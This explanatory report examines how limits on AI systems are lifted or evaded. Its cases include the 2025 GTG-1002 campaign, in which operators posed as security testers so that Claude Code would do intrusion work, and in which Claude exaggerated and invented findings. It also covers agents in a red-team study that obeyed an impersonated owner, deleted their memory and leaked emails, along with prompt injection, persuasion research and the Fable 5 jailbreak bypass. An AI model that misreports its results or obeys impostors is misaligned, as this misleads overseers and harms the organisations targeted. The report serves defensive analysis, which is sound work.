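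A limit survives a change of supplier only if it binds every supplier or the customer. Gantt (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* that restrictions on the government's use of AI should come from legislation, because one company's contract terms are fragile and nobody voted for them. If Congress prohibited the two uses that Anthropic excluded, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude them too, whichever company's model the department bought.

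## People who pose as the principal, and principals who are persuaded

The Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to lift its limits on Claude, and Anthropic knew who was asking. Five months earlier, a group of hackers had got past a different limit by lying to Claude about who they were. An outsider can also pose as the principal, or someone, possibly the delegate, can persuade the real principal to lift a limit.

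### The false security testers of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes worked for the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

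Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with such attacks. But many organisations hire testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and a model that refused all such work would be useless to those testers. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked like ordinary technical work, so Claude did not detect that the tasks together formed an attack.

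Claude then did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, by Anthropic's estimate, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. The operators picked the targets and kept a few decisions for themselves, such as whether to move from scouting a target to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the next step. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming for instance to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

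Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of its sustained activity. Over the next ten days the company banned the accounts it identified and warned the organisations affected. The bans were a capability limit, since people without an account cannot persuade Claude to do anything, but they came after some of the intrusions had succeeded. This description comes from Anthropic, which could see only what the group did through Claude.

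The operators were the users of their accounts, so they did not impersonate a principal. They lied about their employer and about whether the targets had agreed to a test. A genuine tester might have typed the same requests, so Claude could not have told the two apart by the wording.

### Why a text instruction proves nothing about its sender

A language model processes its developer's standing instructions, its owner's requests, web pages and strangers' emails as one sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agents of Chaos* that this makes instructions and other material fundamentally indistinguishable to the model, so instructions cannot be reliably authenticated. A stranger can type "I am the owner" as easily as the owner can. The software that delivers a message may record which account sent it, but that helps only if something checks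 the record.

Shapira and nineteen other researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, an email account, its own computer and access to the chat service Discord. One researcher made a request to an agent called Ash, which he did not own, and said that time was running out. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to give a stranger a social security number, but forwarded the whole email that contained it.

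One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account number had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier refusal and accepted the researcher as its owner. Ash deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the researcher administrative access.

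In a later test, a researcher posing as the same owner told Ash about an invented emergency in which a named man was threatening the owner and others. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list.

The agents also resisted some attempts. One agent dismissed more than fourteen variations of fake system commands and authority labels. Two others rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their real owner and to have lost his accounts to an impostor. They were right to reject it, but they had checked by asking the Discord account that was supposedly stolen, and a thief would have given the same reassuring answer. They also turned down every other kind of proof the sender offered, so an owner who really had lost his account could not have regained control of his agents.

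These cases do not show how often agents obey strangers, because the researchers were looking for failures in early software and had given the agents very broad access. But if an owner gives an agent similar access, a stranger may be able to get it to obey just by using the owner's display name.

### The confused deputy

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, so he never has to speak to the agent or pose as its owner. Suppose a shop's agent reads customers' emails and can change the bank account that receives the shop's income. A stranger cannot change that account himself, but if he sends an email that the agent mistakes for an instruction, the agent may use its own valid access to change the account for him.

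Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. The deputy uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The shop has kept its password secret and the payment system receives a genuine login, so there is no sign of a problem on either side.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examines how common agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for connecting a model to tools such as email and payments, deal with this problem. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher in Chile, read specific versions of the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. He looked for anything that checks the details of an action after the model requests it and before the software carries it out.

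All three frameworks let a developer decide which tools an agent has, which is a capability limit. By default, none checks whether the agent is permitted to send a given amount to a given account. Once an agent has the refund tool, the framework runs any correctly formatted refund request. Developers can add their own check, but they have to know they need one.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap on a mock payment system. He gave LangChain a fixed request, of the kind a deceived model might produce, to redirect a merchant's income to an attacker's account, and LangChain carried it out. He then sent the same request through ScopeGate, a program he wrote to check each request against the operator's rules. ScopeGate blocked it because the attacker's account was not on the approved list.

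He also reports how often 27 models follow planted instructions. Twelve cheaper models attempted the forbidden action in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19%. Rates varied widely within each group, and one flagship model never attempted it. These figures count attempts because the test environment prevented any harm. The wording of the planted text mattered a great deal. Mistral Large, for example, made the attempt in 3% of trials when the instruction was crude, but in 46% when it looked like a necessary step in the user's task.

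ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks, and all 29 unauthorised requests from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal. It also let through all ten legitimate requests in a small test. Since one person wrote the defence and most of its tests, these results are weak evidence of how it would fare against other attackers. The finding about the frameworks' default settings is better supported, because anyone can read the code, though Stripe's servers may make checks that the audit could not cover.

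ScopeGate depends on keeping its rules where the model cannot write to them. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the rules may come from a model's output, even indirectly. If the agent could add an account to the approved list, an attacker could trick it into adding one and then into using it.

### Can an AI system talk its principal round?

A person can still change ScopeGate's list, and an agent can ask them to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how persuasive such a request might be. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations, with analysis plans fixed in advance.

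In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. Persuaders who were random members of the public could win £10, and the other human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them.

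| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

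The fourth experiment measured an action, which was how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI models seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's minds more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were very bad at noticing the false ones.

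Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade, so their results show that the models can do it, but not whether an agent would use this ability to get wider permissions without being told to. The participants also had little at stake. A database administrator who could lose his job over a bad decision would probably be harder to convince than someone giving away part of a £1 bonus.

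In other respects a real delegate may have an easier task. An agent that has worked on a system for weeks is often the principal's main source of information about that system, and the principal may have no quick way to check a long, detailed argument for more access. The agent may also know the principal's habits and worries, but it is unclear whether that would help, since *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on messages tailored to the reader.

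When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections but much less so about permissions, because a principal has to agree only once. The permission then lasts until someone withdraws it, even if the principal has long forgotten why the argument convinced him.

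### Approval by habit

An agent that asks for permission often enough may get it without persuading anyone. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than these requests.

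Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. Even so, a drop of more than two-thirds in the refusal rate within a session is hard to explain without habit.

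Many users stop looking at individual requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That can be good supervision when mistakes are reversible, but interrupting Claude after it has deleted a database is too late.

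Habit makes a limit easier to lift without anyone deciding that it should be. Claude must still ask first, but after fifty requests the user approves a dangerous command almost automatically.

### Which remedies answer forgery, and which answer persuasion

Making a limit harder to lift does not solve either problem, because a principal who believes a faked emergency is real will willingly make the extra effort. Three other remedies work better in some of these cases.

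| Remedy | An impostor who borrows the owner's name | Attackers who pose as security testers | An owner who is persuaded or approves by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed instructions | Stops him, unless he has the owner's key | No help, unless the target must sign too | No help |
| A second approver | Helps if the approver can reach the real owner | Helps if the approver sees the whole operation | Helps if the approver judges independently |
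| A limit that no message can lift | Stops him | Stops them, but also stops genuine testers | Helps until the owner changes the setting |

A digital signature protects against forged messages. The owner's device holds a secret key and uses it to compute a code from the exact words of a message. The receiving software can verify the code without knowing the key, and the check fails if the sender lacks the key or anyone has altered a word. Ordinary software outside the model has to do the checking, because an impostor could also write "signature valid" in the text the model reads. Even comparing the sender's permanent Discord account number with that of Ash's owner would have exposed the impostor in the new channel.

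Signatures can also limit and record what an owner has approved. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes an identity system for AI agents, lists several threats, including an agent that exceeds its budget or continues after its time has run out. To guard against this, software could check a signed approval that states an amount and an end date. The paper also lists the threat of an owner who denies responsibility for what his agent did, which his signature would make harder.

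But a signature proves only who sent an instruction. GTG-1002's operators could have signed their false story with their own keys. To stop them, Anthropic would have needed each target's signed consent to a test, a requirement that would also burden honest testers. Signatures also don't solve the confused deputy problem, since an owner may sign a genuine order to deal with the day's email, and one of those emails may contain planted instructions. A check like ScopeGate's fits that case better. Signatures don't help when the agent has persuaded its owner either, because the owner will sign willingly.

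The main defence against persuasion is a second approver, provided the agent cannot persuade it too. In Claude Code, an automatic check by a second AI model has replaced most requests for the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the actions Claude wants to take, but not Claude's arguments for them. Claude therefore cannot talk it into a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user has already agreed.

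In the study with paid testers, this check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. It did worse in an earlier, harder test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. The check relies on the user's messages to establish what the user wants, so it would probably accept a convincing message from someone who had taken over the account.

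Adding a second approver doesn't help much if one of the two has stopped paying attention. The automatic check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of those, so requiring both to approve would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. The testers would have caught about sixteen if they had been as likely to catch these commands as any others, so people and software apparently missed some of the same things.

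Anthropic also has rules, which it calls hard denies, that the check should never waive, whatever the user says. They cover actions such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. To get such an action done, the user must leave the automatic mode or run the command himself. A forged message in the conversation cannot lift the limit, because lifting it takes a step outside the conversation. An agent could still persuade its user to take that step, which takes only a few seconds.

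An organisation can make persuasion harder by leaving the setting to an administrator who never talks to the agent. Anthropic lets companies add their own hard denies for actions they never want to allow, even at an employee's request. The agent would then have to persuade the employee, who would have to persuade the administrator, so someone is more likely to check a false claim. But the administrator may be unavailable in a real emergency.

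## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model released with two sets of permissions

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations. Someone who wanted help with hacking had to get past either Fable's safeguards or Anthropic's vetting.

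Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass some of those safeguards. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls, which are legal restrictions on giving technology to foreigners, and Anthropic withdrew both models. By 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable for everyone, with a stricter classifier, and Mythos for a list of American organisations.

### Who got which version

Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker break into a system. In April, Anthropic gave the first one, Mythos Preview, only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that run or defend important software. Anthropic wanted them to fix their flaws before attackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 American companies and then added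 about 40 more.

That arrangement also kept everyone else from using the model for ordinary work. With Fable, Anthropic tried to hold back only the dangerous abilities. Based on early data, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to a weaker model, and that Fable performed about as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions.

| Version | Who could use it | Hacking requests | Biology and chemistry requests |
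|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | A weaker model answers | A weaker model answers most of them |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Mythos answers | Safeguards stay on |
| Biology access (planned) | A few vetted researchers | A weaker model answers | The full model answers |

All three rows describe the same underlying model, so these are permission limits, and the ability to hack remains in Fable's weights. A thief who copied those weights could run them without the classifiers and would then have Mythos 5 as well.

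### How the classifiers work

Fable's classifiers look for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier detects one of them, it stops Fable from responding. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

This fallback adds a capability limit to the permission limit. Opus 4.8 is worse at hacking than Fable, so even a user who talks it into helping gets less from it. But the fallback only works if the classifier detects the request.

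In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing (hired attacks on a client's own systems). The classifiers should block these too.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers let many of these through but also block a large share.
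- **Benign uses**, such as debugging. The classifiers should allow these, but sometimes block them by mistake.

The 2025 hackers had posed as security testers to get help with high-risk requests. Anthropic therefore planned to block such requests on Fable until it had better ways to limit them to "known good actors".

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Suppose users send 10,000 security requests in a day, and 20 of them are harmful. A narrow margin might block 16 of the harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, while a wide margin might block 19 and 3,000. The wide margin stops three more harmful requests but also blocks 2,800 more harmless ones, which makes sense only if the harm it prevents is very large.

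The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak gets the user into the margin, where requests are mostly harmless, but a universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of dangerous help. Anthropic said at the launch that ruling out universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. It also monitors use and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help it spot new attacks.

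Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, with rewards on offer, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a short trial. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak.

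### A limit that users could not see

Fable also had a safeguard that detected requests about advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, and deliberately weakened the answers without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, its public safety document, and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

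A user who got one of these answers could easily have concluded that Fable was bad at the task, mistaking a permission limit for a capability limit. AI researchers protested within hours, and some called the practice "secret sabotage". The day after the release, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. The company kept the restriction itself. By 11 June, the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described the hidden safeguard as the initial version.

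### From a bug report to a shutdown

The Amazon researchers who found the bypass told Anthropic about it. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government learned of the bypass almost by accident. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and he did so that day. He added that the hacking abilities of every leading company's models worried him.

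The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter that required a government licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it could obey the directive only by cutting everyone off. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by 10 p.m. Anthropic could do this in an evening because the models ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. A developer that had published its model's weights could not have recalled them.

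The order took little time to issue or to obey. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it unprecedented. Since 2009, the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the technology behind it, was not an export. A bill in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

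Lutnick's department published neither its letter nor its reasons at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Outsiders therefore could not easily judge whether the danger justified the order. Some suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. By contrast, a Canadian minister who overrules the central bank has to publish the directive.

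### How serious was the bypass?

The government and Anthropic gave different answers. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials claim that the bypass gave Fable's users the full hacking abilities of Mythos and that the company brushed off their concerns. According to the Miami Herald, David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix or remove the model and that "Dario refused". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

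Anthropic replied most fully in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It says Fable had identified some software vulnerabilities for the Amazon researchers and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says it then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin and given no access to the abilities that set Mythos apart.

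Several outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who has advised on international export rules, read a copy of the research and saw no bypass of Fable's safeguards against hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. They argued that the order weakened American defences by taking a useful tool from the people who fix software.

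This evidence favours Anthropic, but it is limited. Moussouris got the research from Anthropic, and many of the letter's signatories wanted the tool back. Weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers got Fable to do, but a more determined attacker might have got something worse from Fable by the same route. However, the government never published evidence for its much stronger claim, and on 26 June CNAS still considered the severity contested.

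Even if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, the design has a serious weakness. Fable and Mythos share their weights, so a universal jailbreak would turn every Fable account into something close to a Mythos account. The attacker would not need data, a training run or anyone's consent. Such a jailbreak may be hard to find, though CNAS reports that the British institute found one for GPT-5.5 after six hours of testing. Once found, it can spread to other people as ordinary text.

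### The return

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The institutions' foreign employees could use it too, and so could Anthropic's. Restoring Mythos first makes sense if the government was mainly concerned about who the users were, because it could check a list of institutions but not the general public. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

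On 30 June he lifted the controls entirely, and Fable was available again the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

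Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Both claims are Anthropic's own, and the 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block others. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

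The repair took less than three weeks and did not change the main model. To remove the hacking ability itself, Anthropic would have had to change the weights, and the Glasswing partners would have needed a separate model.

The dispute also showed that the government and the company had no shared way of rating a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4, based on four questions:

1. How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools he already has?
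2. How many kinds of attack does it work for?
3. How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily can someone else get hold of it?

If the answer to the first question is that the jailbreak adds nothing, it scores 0 and the other questions don't matter. Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the June bypass would presumably have scored 0 on Anthropic's own scale. That score may be right, but Anthropic has a product to sell and should not be the only one to assign it. CNAS proposes similar criteria and would have two government bodies reproduce each reported jailbreak and judge how dangerous it is.

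### Relaxing the safeguards

Anthropic soon began to loosen Fable's limits. At launch, Fable's biology classifier had blocked almost all biology requests, including ordinary health questions. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts inside and outside Anthropic, used the rules to produce new training examples, and retrained the classifier. It introduced the new version on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to another model. By then the fallback for biology was Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, so users whose requests were still blocked could also expect better answers.

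In September Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and allowed the new model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its coding agent could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Less than three months earlier, the Amazon researchers had mostly gotten Fable to find vulnerabilities, and the government had treated their report as a national security matter. The new model was also better at hacking, so Anthropic gave it more cautious safeguards than its weaker models.

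Some of this loosening probably helped security, since defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them. But customers had complained about false alarms since the launch, and a company in a competitive market has a strong reason to listen to them. A safeguard that its owner can adjust in a few weeks will face the same pressure after every release. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a given change made the classifier more accurate or only more permissive.

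OpenAI also restricts hacking abilities by choosing who gets them. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of approved partners. In September, it created a lasting division between users of GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full abilities, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, a September 2026 report by Axios. OpenAI plans to relax the safeguards for more users through a programme called Daybreak. As with Fable and Mythos, the model has the ability and the company decides who may use it. But OpenAI announced its restriction before the release, while the government imposed its controls on Anthropic's models after the public had started using them.

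### Vetting the users

Vetted access depends on choosing the right people. Anthropic now runs one verification programme for security work and another for the life sciences, and each relaxes only the safeguards that would otherwise block its members' work. Applicants have to convince Anthropic rather than the model, and Anthropic can check who they are and take longer than a conversation to decide.

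Anthropic and the government had already disagreed about who should be on the list. Before June the government approved 111 more organisations for Mythos Preview, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The company named in some of those reports denied this. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Cutting off a user prevents further use of the model, but Anthropic cannot take back any vulnerabilities the user has already found with it.

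## Models that were never taught a subject

Fable 5's classifiers left its hacking ability intact in the weights. A developer can instead leave a subject out of a model's training, so that a jailbreak unlocks much less. Researchers have begun to measure how much text it takes to teach a model the missing subject. Their figures range from about 100,000 tokens to more than 300 million.

### How a developer filters training data

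A language model gets most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. Data filtering removes documents about a subject before pretraining begins. The hard part is finding these documents among the hundreds of millions in a training collection.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for the kind of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They worked mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, and used fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Their filter had four steps:

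1. An AI model read 24,453 scientific documents on the subject and listed their key terms.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents passed this search and stayed in.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, scored the documents that the search had flagged.
4. The researchers dropped the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

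A word search takes almost no computing, and the classifier read only the flagged documents, so the filtering used less than 1% of the computing that went into training. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document the search flagged, including many harmless ones. They preferred to remove too much because a model can learn from whatever the filter misses.

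### Why unlearning comes undone

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is a common unlearning method. It trains a finished model until text on the unwanted subject produces scrambled activity in its middle layers, while other text produces the same activity as before. Circuit breaking, a similar method, pushes the activity in a direction unrelated to its original direction.

Models treated this way do badly on tests of the subject, but a method can produce that result by blocking access to the knowledge without erasing it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing techniques of this kind within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a batch of text.

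The best evidence that circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in a model comes from fine-tuning that was not meant to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the biology they had tried to suppress. The models with circuit breaking soon began to answer the biology questions again. The articles could hardly have taught them the answers, so the models must have still contained the knowledge. The filtered models did not improve on the questions after the same fine-tuning.

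A company that fine-tunes an "unlearned" model on its own customer letters could undo the unlearning without noticing. For anyone who has the weights, unlearning is closer to a trained refusal than to a capability limit, even though it looks like a capability limit in tests of the finished model.

### The biology filter under attack

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on 550 billion tokens each. Testing what the models knew was difficult. The standard multiple-choice questions had four options each, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test that scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options.

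The unfiltered model scored 36% on the second test, and the model with the strictest filter scored 24%, which is no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they scored 43% and 35%. The filtered model may have kept some knowledge, or it may still have found ways to guess.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents that had supplied the filter's key terms. They went through the documents twice, in about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted the attack throughout, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training did.

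The researchers do not claim that filtering the training data is enough. Someone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning already has the chips, code and skill to run several thousand, and the extra steps cost little. The models were also weak for their size, had not been trained as chatbots, and were tested only on factual questions. Such a test cannot show whether a filtered model would be less useful to someone working in a laboratory.

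One attempt to strengthen the filter failed. The researchers used an AI model to rewrite the biology documents with errors, then mixed the false versions into the training data, hoping to leave the trained model misinformed as well as ignorant. The false documents often raised its scores instead. The researchers suspect that even false biology familiarised the model with the subject's vocabulary, which helped it guess.

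Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of content. Other groups have removed rude and hateful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude, whereas a particular laboratory technique appears in few documents and is hard to reconstruct without them. If they are right, hacking would be hard to filter, because much of it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

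### What the 7,000-fold figure measures

A whole-document filter has to keep or drop all of an article on greenhouse farming that mentions *E. coli* once. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as the subject to remove because the models they could afford to train were too small to have any dangerous abilities worth measuring. They tried to preserve the neighbouring subject, biology. In documents that their classifier labelled medical, only about half the tokens were about medicine.

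The researchers tried two ways of filtering out medical tokens. In the milder version, the model still reads the tokens but never trains on predicting them. In the stricter one, a blank marker also replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them. The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters, and the filtered ones scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one of them listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

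Rathi and Radford summarise the effect of the stricter version as a 7,000-fold slowdown in computing. This figure measures how little the model learned about the subject during its original training, not how much computing it would take to restore the subject later.

The calculation begins with the model's loss. For every token in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log *p*, so a lower loss means better predictions. Let L_f(C) be the loss on medical text of a filtered model trained with an amount of computing C, and L_u(C) the loss of an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford look for the smaller amount C′ at which the unfiltered model does equally badly:

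L_u(C′) = L_f(C)

The slowdown is C divided by C′. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model it was over 7,000 with the stricter token filter and about 30 with a document filter.

The filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. Larger models were also trained on proportionally more text, so computing grew roughly with the square of model size, and an unfiltered model that bad would have about 22 million parameters. The smallest model Rathi and Radford trained had 61 million, so the exact 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending a trend line below that size. The comparison with document filtering is probably more reliable than that figure.

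A separate test measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers the models needed before their loss matched the unfiltered model's. The model with the stricter token filter needed about 13 times as much text as one treated with RMU, while the document-filtered model needed only about 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

The RMU model shows why the two measures have to be considered separately. Before fine-tuning, its loss on medical text was about three times that of the strictly filtered model, so it was far less capable by that measure. A couple of fine-tuning steps removed most of the difference.

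### Training against the subject

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), working at EPFL in Switzerland, also chose medicine as the subject to filter out. They removed the most medical fifth of their training text and used the most medical quarter of that fifth as negative examples.

An ordinary training step changes the weights θ so as to reduce the loss L on some text. In simplified form:

θ ← θ − η∇L

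Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After every 50 ordinary steps, Glarou and Jaggi take one step on medical text with the sign reversed:

θ ← θ + cη∇L

The extra steps make the model worse at predicting medical text, and the number c sets the strength of each one. The ordinary steps in between repair most of the damage to other subjects. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

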